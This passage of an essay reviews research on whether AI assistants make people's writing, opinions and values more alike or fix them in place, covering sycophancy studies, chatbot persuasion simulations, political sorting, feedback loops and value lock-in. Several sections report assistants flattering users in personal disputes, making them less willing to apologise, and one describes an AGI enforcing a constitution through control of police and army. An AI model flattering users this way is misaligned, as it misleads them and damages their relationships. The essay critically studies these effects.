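Polishing by AI could make people's writing more alike without making their opinions more alike, just as standard spelling made English texts look more alike without making writers agree about religion. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that the effect extends to thought. The ideas that occur to people depend partly on cues around them, and an assistant that suggests the same phrases to millions of users gives them all the same cues. But much of the paper's evidence about opinions comes from text written by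 models, which doesn't show what users think.

A few findings concern the content of people's writing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research by Abdulhai and colleagues in which nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions after prolonged use of a language model. *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds* quotes an NBC News report in which heavy users' answers differed in meaning from those of people who used models little or not at all. But the essays may be neutral only because their writers let the model hedge, and heavy users may have had different opinions to begin with.

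The experiments with deliberately slanted writing suggestions are stronger evidence that writing with AI can change people's minds, but they don't show that people who write alike generally share the same values.

### A pull towards experts and the middle

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that language models are "a technocratising force" that moves it back to experts. The term comes from his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Part of his argument, as quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), is that companies hope to profit from selling expert-level intelligence, and that partisan or false answers would work against this and bring legal risks. According to the news site Hvylya, Williams accepts that expert opinion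 is often wrong and that its greater influence might reduce the diversity of ideas in society.

His argument is most convincing on questions that experts can answer. If every chatbot gives the same account of vaccine safety, users' beliefs about vaccines may well converge. But no expert can tell the woman with the job offer how much her career should matter. She could share everyone else's beliefs about long-distance relationships and still have different priorities.

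In a March 2026 *Financial Times* article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses to study how leading chatbots steer political conversations. All of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled people towards the centre-left, and Grok towards the centre-right. Grok would therefore make committed conservatives more moderate but move most other people to the right. The chatbots almost never endorsed conspiracy theories, such as those about rigged elections.

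However, the users in this test were also language models. The technologist James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch made these simulated users discuss politics with the chatbots, then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of its original opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's. So the test measured the chatbots' answers, not changes in people. Rosen-Birch adds that Burn-Murdoch justified the weights by citing experiments in which chatbots were told to persuade people, and that even those experiments don't support a 20% shift for everyone.

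This method also makes convergence very likely, because it is the earlier formula with p set at 0.2. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the spread of opinions falls to 80% of its original size. If it gives each user an answer halfway between that shared answer and the user's own opinion, the spread falls to 90%. The simulated users could become more varied only if the chatbot's answers varied more than their own opinions did.

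That may be why Burn-Murdoch still found moderation when the chatbots knew a user's politics. Rosen-Birch's criticism that the article ignores sycophancy is unfair, because Burn-Murdoch reports allowing for it. But a weighted average can't represent a person who becomes more extreme after hearing partial agreement.

Some experiments have found convergence in real people. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that chatbots significantly reduced polarization in two randomized trials with representative American samples. Brady and Finkel, two researchers at Northwestern University, doubt that everyday chatbots will do the same. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, they argue that the encouraging results come from chatbots designed to challenge users, whereas a company that depends on advertising makes money by keeping them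 talking. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026. It says that adverts don't influence answers, but Brady and Finkel are more concerned that the need to hold users' attention will gradually affect how the company designs the product.

Williams and his critics draw opposite conclusions from commercial incentives, but both could be partly right. A company might make its assistant accurate about vaccines, where errors are embarrassing, and have it flatter a user about a quarrel with her sister, where nobody can easily prove the assistant wrong.

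### Telling users they are right

Assistants tend to take the user's side in personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone asked whether they were in the wrong and other Reddit users said they were. In 51% of cases, on average, the models told the poster they were not at fault.

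The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its replies were better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Because the experiment compared the two chatbots with each other, it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much came from criticism making them less sure.

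The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. If the woman with the job offer and her partner each consulted such an assistant, both might become surer that the other should compromise. Flattery could therefore make people disagree more about particular cases while moving their values in the same direction, by making them all somewhat more self-centred.

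Flattery may also affect attitudes. Steve Rathje and colleagues gave their main finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which *Pander Score* (2026) cites. If people on both sides of an issue become more extreme, the spread of views grows. Greater confidence alone leaves the spread unchanged, but may make people's views harder to change later.

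Assistants do not always follow their users' views. The models in Pradhan and colleagues' audit mostly criticized users who disagreed with them, which would tend to make users more alike. Timoneda found that some assistants did follow users' views on abortion, and did so more as users revealed more about themselves. Most systems accommodated liberals more readily than conservatives, though Claude and Grok did not. An assistant that reinforces one side more than the other would shift users' average view as well as change how widely their views vary.

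The k in the earlier formula probably depends on the subject. It seems close to 0 on climate change, where most assistants gave everyone the same answer, and much higher in personal disputes, where a user describes only her own side. On politics, it falls in between and depends on the assistant.

### Assistants that remember their users

Companies increasingly let assistants remember earlier conversations and use personal information, which could in principle give every user a different adviser. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested some of the effects on 992 people, who talked with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model kept no information between sessions, another received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third received a description of the user based on a long questionnaire.

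Over the five days, people's sense of closeness to the model and their views of its competence and usefulness changed mainly because they used it repeatedly, whether or not it was personalized. Personalization did affect some attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. The Google DeepMind researchers didn't measure opinions or values, so the study can't show whether personalized assistants make people more varied. It does suggest that users can feel close to an assistant that knows little about them.

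Personalized advice can still reflect the same values for everyone. An assistant that remembers that the woman's father is ill might advise her to stay, and advise someone with no family nearby to go. The advice differs because the facts differ, but the assistant may be giving family the same importance in both cases. Personalization preserves differences in values only if the assistant also adapts its priorities to each user's.

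ChatGPT appears to adapt its answers to a user's politics to some extent. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Its answers varied with the politics it could infer. When it had no such information, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users.

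Adapting answers this way could make people within each party more alike. If an assistant infers from a user's opinion on taxes that she is conservative and then gives her conservative advice about family life, her views may fit the usual party pattern more closely over time. The answers also mostly reflected American perspectives, even though the researchers hadn't said where the user lived. People in other countries might therefore get advice tailored to one of two American outlooks, neither of which is their own.

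### Choosing an assistant that agrees

Users can also choose assistants whose politics match their own. In an experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals chose a left-leaning chatbot over a right-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. About three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot.

People sort themselves among commercial systems too, though less sharply. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one that paid participants for accurate answers.

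Whether sorting drives people apart depends on whether the assistants recommend more extreme views than their users hold. Suppose half the population has an average view of 3 and the other half an average of 7, and each half uses its own assistant for a year, with p at 0.02. If the assistants recommend 4 and 6, the gap between the two halves shrinks from 4 points to 2.7. If they recommend 2 and 8, the gap grows to 5.3. In both cases, people within each half become much more alike.

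Burn-Murdoch's results suggest that today's chatbots resemble the first case, since even Grok was more moderate than committed conservatives. He reports that the moderating effect remained after he accounted for partisan differences in which chatbots people use. Törnberg and colleagues worry that sorting could eventually lead to the second case. If companies train each assistant on feedback from its own users, an assistant that starts slightly to the right would attract more conservatives, learn from them and move further right.

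To test part of this process, the researchers trained paired copies of three openly available models on simulated feedback. In each pair, 90% of the feedback represented Democrats for one copy and Republicans for the other. Depending on the model, the two copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. For one model, the differences also extended strongly to subjects left out of the training.

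The researchers chose the 90–10 split as a stress test, and it is far more extreme than the sorting in the experiment with people. A gentler form of training, which they tried on two of the models, produced different answers to less than 4% of the questions. In a separate test on a smaller model, disagreement fell from 32% to 4% when feedback came from the whole population instead of each copy's own audience.

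Törnberg and colleagues also simulated 5,000 users and four models that were similar at first. The models moved apart only when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly to their own audiences. Some settings based on the experiments led to divergence and others did not. A company with users from both parties could prevent much of the divergence by balancing their feedback. Rival companies with different audiences would have to coordinate, which may be difficult if each wants to please its own customers.

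Sorting also requires people to use different assistants, but by some estimates ChatGPT accounts for most use. If most people stay with it, differences in how it answers different users will probably matter more than differences between companies' assistants. In an exploratory test by Törnberg and colleagues, a model trained on feedback from both parties gave self-described Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of questions.

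### Within countries and between them

Assistants might favour each country's political mainstream, like the assistant in the earlier example that voiced each town's majority view. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on issues in Sweden's 2026 election. The answers tended towards the positions of the largest party, the Social Democrats, although Grok's were equally close to those of the centre-right Moderates. If chatbots also favour the largest party elsewhere, they would pull voters in different countries towards different policies.

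Personal advice might instead make people in different countries more alike. If users everywhere moved towards the individualist advice in Jeripity Venkata's audit, Nigerians would probably move furthest, because their survey answers differed most from it. The differences between countries would then shrink. People within each country might also become more alike, unless only some of them used assistants.

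Researchers have evidence of both kinds of convergence in writing. Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian writing became more like American writing, and Sourati and colleagues found less variety within collections of English texts. Walter measured convergence in political opinions within the United States, but in trials of chatbots intended to reduce polarization. In the experiment with AI "thinking partners", American participants' value priorities showed no sign of having become more alike.

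Nobody appears to have measured whether assistants bring the values of people in different countries closer together. The evidence so far comes from assistants' answers, which can show which values assistants might push people toward, but not whether people's values changed. To test this, researchers could recruit people in India and the United States, have a random half in each country use the same assistant regularly, and give everyone a values questionnaire before the study and again several months later. They would need to compare both the gap between the two countries' averages and the spread within each country, because either could shrink while the other grew.

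## Could the influence fix a society's values in place?

A value can be dominant without lasting, and it can last without being impossible to change. Suppose 90% of a country's people come to believe that careers should come before relationships. That belief is dominant, though it might go out of fashion within ten years. If 90% still hold it a century later, it is persistent. It is irreversible only if people could not get rid of it even when many wanted to. Beliefs can also persist without being dominant, as those of small religious communities often do.

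A rough way to test whether assistants' influence is reversible is to ask what would happen if they stopped expressing a value. Many users would probably drift back toward their earlier views, since most measured effects of conversations faded at least partly within weeks. But in a population where people copy the majority, a view that assistants had spread to more than half the population would keep spreading without them.

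Writers sometimes mean different things by "lock-in". The EA Forum glossary entry *Value lock-in* describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". The economist Robin Hanson's book review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* describes a time when the values that control actions stop changing, which is a weaker condition because values can stop changing while change remains possible.

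### The case that values could last indefinitely

Hanson was reviewing *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which the philosopher William MacAskill made value lock-in a central concern. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill writes that if lock-in happens, open-minded and exploratory values would be better than narrow ones, but removing the risk altogether would be better still.

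Values have always changed, but MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the causes of change could disappear. In the past, rulers died and could not choose their successors' values. Rivals competed with them, and inventions and natural disasters upset their plans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, might remove most of these causes of change.

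MacAskill takes part of this argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A world government that wanted its constitution to last forever could build an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and give the AGI control of the police and the army. The government could keep copies of the AGI in several places so no single accident would destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals.

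A government would not need all of this at the start. In MacAskill's example, leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

MacAskill finds lock-in hard to define. Defining it as a state that nobody could leave would exclude a society whose ruler could change it but never wants to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead consider a feature of society locked in once its long-run future has become much less uncertain. By this definition, a value could be locked in before most people hold it.

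These scenarios need someone with enormous power who wants to make certain values permanent, which ordinary use of assistants does not involve. Assistants could still influence the values that powerful people hold when they make such a decision. Even a temporary shift in those values could have permanent effects if a country's leaders acted on it before it faded.

### How a group can mistake its own echo for evidence

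Lock-in might also happen without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a feedback loop in which assistants learn from people whom assistants have already influenced. In the model, one assistant and N−1 users all try to estimate the same number, such as the share of long-distance couples who separate within a year.

In each round, every user makes a new observation, such as hearing how one couple got on. The observations are imprecise but correct on average. Each user then combines their own evidence with the assistant's latest estimate, and the assistant combines all the users' latest estimates. Everyone gives more weight to estimates that come with more confidence. In the model, confidence works like a count of the observations behind an estimate.

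Each side mistakenly treats the other as an independent source. The assistant's estimate already reflects what the woman told it earlier, so when she adds that estimate to her own evidence, she counts the same evidence twice. She then reports her increased confidence to the assistant, which passes it on to everyone.

Let λ₁ be the weight the assistant gives to each user's confidence, and λ₂ the weight users give to the assistant's. A weight of 1 means taking the reported confidence at face value, and 0.1 means dividing it by ten. Suppose each user's confidence includes c observations' worth of old evidence. The assistant adds up what it hears and gets (N−1)λ₁c. Each user then takes in λ₂ times that amount, so what comes back is

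(N−1)λ₁λ₂c

Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies the old evidence by (N−1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, the echo fades and new observations eventually bring everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while new observations keep arriving at a steady rate. Soon they hardly count, and the group is stuck with whatever its earliest observations suggested. The threshold is

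(N−1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

With 100 users and one assistant, N is 101. If both weights are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. The group still reaches the truth but becomes far too confident on the way. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21, and ten trips around the loop multiply the old evidence by almost seven, so a group can get stuck even if everyone discounts what they hear by 89%. If both weights fall to 0.09, only 12% of the old evidence remains after ten trips.

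### What the threshold does and doesn't prove

Qiu and colleagues describe the result as lock-in to a false belief, but they prove only that the group will not settle on exactly the right number. The error may be tiny: solving the model's equations for 100 users with both weights at 0.11 gives a final estimate that typically misses the truth by about 3% of the typical error in a single observation. A large error would require something the model leaves out, such as a bias shared by the early observations. The greater danger is the group's confidence, because if the true number changed later, new observations would barely affect what anyone believed.

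With a billion users, weights of only about 0.00003 would be enough to cross the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the assistant averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N−1) and the product is λ₂, however many users there are. The echo then grows only if users trust the assistant's stated confidence more than their own.

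Whether the threshold matters in practice therefore depends on whether an assistant treats a million users who agree as a million separate pieces of evidence. Nobody has measured how much weight a real assistant gives to users' views. Companies may not have a record of these weights either, because they train on samples of feedback and many other kinds of data.

The model fits values less well than facts. If a question of value has no true answer, the theorem's conclusion that the group misses the truth has no meaning. The loop could still make people more confident in what they already believe, and there might be less to correct it. But this extends the model by analogy, and the theorem does not prove it.

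Filtering AI-written text out of training data would not necessarily break the loop. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that the loop runs through people, since models have already influenced people's behaviour by the time anyone records it as human data. If a user absorbs an assistant's view of family life and later explains it in her own words, the company would have no way to recognize its assistant's influence.

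### Simulated people and real messages

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with opinions expressed in ordinary language. Copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. They included whether a falling population is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

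The authority had no information of its own and only summarized everyone's opinions. The simulated people, who had instructions about how far to trust it, then revised their views. On all four topics, their views ended up close together and near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they had clustered around 0.9.

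The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement even when the authority adds no information. But the simulated people were all copies of one language model, and language models tend to adopt the majority opinion in groups. The simulated people also had no families, experiences or news to draw on between rounds, while a real user who was unsure about Ginsburg could read a biography. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how groups of AI agents behave than about how a society would.

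The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over one year. They used a language model to list the concepts in users' messages and to pick out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, with general concepts branching into more specific ones. They counted diversity as high when two randomly chosen concepts were only distantly related.

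If assistants learn from users and then influence them, an update trained on newer human data might speed up the loss of diversity. The researchers tested whether the trend in diversity changed abruptly on the day the website switched to a new version, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the diversity of value-laden concepts turned downward at all three updates they could test. But four of the five other measures showed no significant fall for the last GPT-3.5 update.

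Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. This may be because the two models had different users, or because people moved some kinds of task from one model to the other.

A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the results did not just reflect people joining and leaving. All six estimates suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why diversity fell when new versions arrived.

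Even a clear fall would be weak evidence of agreement among users. The analysis counted the concepts people mentioned, so two users who argued opposite sides on abortion would look alike. An update could also change what people used the model for without changing their opinions. A stronger test would randomly vary the assistant's answers for real users and track both their messages and their values. Qiu and colleagues suggest doing this with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

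### An assistant that holds users to their own past

Values could also get stuck without becoming uniform. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled personal assistants that learn what each user values and then reinforce it. Suppose an assistant has learned over several years that a woman is ambitious. When her father falls ill, she might start to care more about family, but the assistant keeps recommending whatever would help her get promoted.

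The Google DeepMind researchers assume that some values suit a person's circumstances best and that these change over time. Experience moves the user towards them by a fraction w of the remaining distance in each step. The assistant pulls her back towards its picture of her with strength a, while the picture catches up with her current values at speed u. If circumstances change steadily, the number of steps by which her values lag behind settles at

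(1 + a/u) / w

With w at 0.05 and no assistant, she is 20 steps behind. Adding an assistant, with its pull (a) and update rate (u) both at the researchers' default of 0.1, increases the lag to 40 steps. If the pull is four times as strong, the lag grows to 100 steps, but it returns to 40 if the assistant also updates its picture four times as fast.

Users in the model rely on the assistant less if its picture of them stops fitting. This protects them less than it seems to, because an assistant that holds a user back also keeps its picture of her accurate. She keeps trusting it while both fall behind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape because it hides how outdated the assistant's picture has become.

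The delay can spread from people to institutions. If laws and customs follow what most people value, they will change more slowly when people do, which in turn gives people less reason to change. In the researchers' equation, if institutions respond to people's values as quickly as people learn from experience, society changes at half the speed of outside pressures without assistants, and at a third of their speed if a and u are equal. Chatbots' tendency to favour existing policies could add to the delay.

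People's values can still differ greatly under this kind of stagnation, because the assistant keeps each user close to their own past values. Those differences shrink if the company also builds its own values into every assistant. In an extension of the model, such built-in values made separate communities more alike even when their members had little contact with one another.

The model contains no data about real users, and its central assumption, that adapting to circumstances is good, is debatable. People are sometimes right to keep a value that has become unpopular or hard to live by, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can be morally necessary. They propose an assistant that reduces its influence when a user's values no longer suit the times, but somebody would have to decide which values those are.

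### When better results now mean slower progress later

Another argument is that reliance on AI could use up the variety that new ideas come from. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) builds on a model by Joseph Henrich in which everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most do worse than the person they copied, but results vary, and in a large population a few do better. The next generation copies the best of them, so skills improve.

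In this model, AI reduces the average copying error, which helps, but it also reduces the spread of results, which makes exceptional successes rarer. Zhong and colleagues compare people who use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing the work themselves, with people who use it as a substitute, letting it do most of the work. In their main example, complementary use cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitution cuts both by half.

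The model's formula for skill shows why this matters. In a population of N people, the best of a new generation exceeds the previous best by an average of

β(ln N + 0.58) − α

where α is the copying error and β is the spread. The table uses 1,000 people, with α at 4 and β at 1 when nobody uses AI. These starting values are illustrative.

| How people use AI | Typical learner, compared with the person copied | Best learner, compared with the previous best |
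|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −3.4 | +3.5 |
| As a complement | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| As a substitute | −1.7 | +1.7 |

A typical person gets the best results by letting AI do the work, but a population in which everyone does so improves only half as fast. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, groups that adopted this kind of substitution were ahead at first, but groups that used AI to complement their own work overtook them after 18 generations. But individuals see only their own results, and when anyone could copy anyone else's habits, substitution took over the whole population.

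Group selection could prevent this. If people mostly learn from their own group, a group of complementary users has time to outperform the others, whose members then copy its habits. In one simulation, this happened when 85% of learning about how to use AI took place within groups. Across a broader set of runs with different settings, complementary use spread reliably only when that share was above about 90%.

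Such boundaries may be hard to maintain when people everywhere use the same few assistants and can see how others use them. The model also concerns skills that can be ranked. A group with more varied ideas about family life will not necessarily do better in any way that its neighbours notice and want to copy. Even if it did, the neighbours might copy its technology or institutions and keep their own values. The model supports a concern about stagnation in art or technology more directly than one about values. Zhong and colleagues say it lacks strong empirical validation even for art and technology.

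### Culture that no longer depends on people

Jan Kulveit, who helped develop the idea that AI could gradually disempower people, worries less about culture stagnating than about where it might go. In 1856, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, around 40,000 people starved, and the prophecy lost its believers because it had ruined their community.

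Kulveit argues that the harm a culture can do has always been limited because ideas have needed living people to remember and repeat them. An idea that destroyed everyone who held it would disappear too. Similarly, a virus that kills its hosts too quickly has little chance to spread. But a virus that spreads mainly in one species can remain deadly to another that it infects only occasionally. If ideas came to spread mainly from one AI system to another, their survival would no longer depend on whether they were good for people.

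A small loop of this kind began when Google's AI, drawing on an old Reddit joke, recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems later cited the article when they recommended glue again. Kulveit expects any harm to be less direct than the cattle killing. A more likely danger is an idea that persuades people to devote money and effort to spreading it through AI, such as the belief that humanity ought to hand over the future to machines.

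People would still choose what to read and which assistants to pay for, but Kulveit argues that buying power and votes wouldn't help them reject a harmful idea that had already changed their preferences, because culture also shapes what people want. For example, the Xhosa might well have voted for the cattle killing of 1856–57, which led to famine.

For now, the selection that Kulveit fears is weak. An idea that arises in a private conversation has no direct way to reach other assistants unless someone publishes it or a company trains on it. Companies also withdraw models that embarrass them. These limits will weaken as AI agents exchange more messages and prepare more of the training data. If people lost control over cultural change as a result, they would find it hard to regain, even though culture might keep changing quickly instead of locking in one value for ever.

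### What could keep values changing

Frequent replacement of models should work against lock-in, because no assistant stays in use for long. Replacement helps most if each new model learns from people whose values have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. In Tomašev and colleagues' equation, an assistant that catches up faster holds its users back less. But a new model may learn from people whom the old one influenced, or be given the same written rules. The WildChat results, though limited evidence, associate model updates with less diversity.

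If one company dominates, updates to its assistant might make values vary from year to year without making them vary much between people at any one time. The company could also keep its assistant's values fixed across every update. Rival companies that trained their assistants to follow a common set of rules would have almost the same effect.

Competition can help prevent values from becoming fixed because it gives people alternatives. MacAskill counts competition between companies, countries and ideologies among the main historical causes of change. *What is lock in* cites Riedel's definition, in which values become locked in when a single decision-making agency controls the world and its values never change. Having several AI companies offers less protection if their assistants express nearly the same values, as current ones do on everyday dilemmas.

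Even partial coordination could remove much of the remaining difference. Törnberg and colleagues tested shared feedback on copies of a small model. When a quarter of each copy's feedback came from the general population, disagreement between the copies fell by a third. Without sharing, the copies moved further apart as each learned from more of its own users, even though those users had not become more extreme.

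Companies that want to avoid political polarization have a reason to share feedback or agree on common standards, but doing so would make their assistants more alike. Törnberg and colleagues point out that anyone setting a shared target has to decide whose preferences it represents and how it treats minorities. Companies could compromise by agreeing on tests for accuracy and manipulation while remaining free to differ on contested values.

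People's own experience is harder for companies to control. A woman who moves for a job and is miserable learns something no assistant told her. In the feedback-loop model, users' observations keep moving their beliefs towards the truth as long as the echo is weak. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, doubling the speed at which people learn from experience halves the delay. Neither effect depends on how many companies there are. But a dominant assistant could still influence how people interpret their experience, for instance by attributing the woman's misery to poor time management rather than to the distance from her partner.

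A backlash like the one against "delve" could also slow the spread of a value, if people could spot the value. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) argues that people may react against a form of language once it is common enough in AI writing for them to recognize it. Unlike rivalry, this reaction might grow stronger if one company dominated, because everyone would encounter the same habits.

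Developers could also build variety into assistants. Zhong and colleagues recommend training several specialized models on different data instead of one general model on everything. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model of writing and finds that a shared assistant can reduce diversity to low levels, while personalization and writers' own preferences can preserve it. An assistant personalized to a user's values would have to leave her free to change them, or it would produce the delay that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

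A dominant company could do more for diversity of values than a small one because its choices reach more people. For example, it could offer several assistants that weigh career and family differently and let users switch between them. But it could also withdraw them in a single update, and if the company had no serious rival, users who preferred that variety would have nowhere else to find it.
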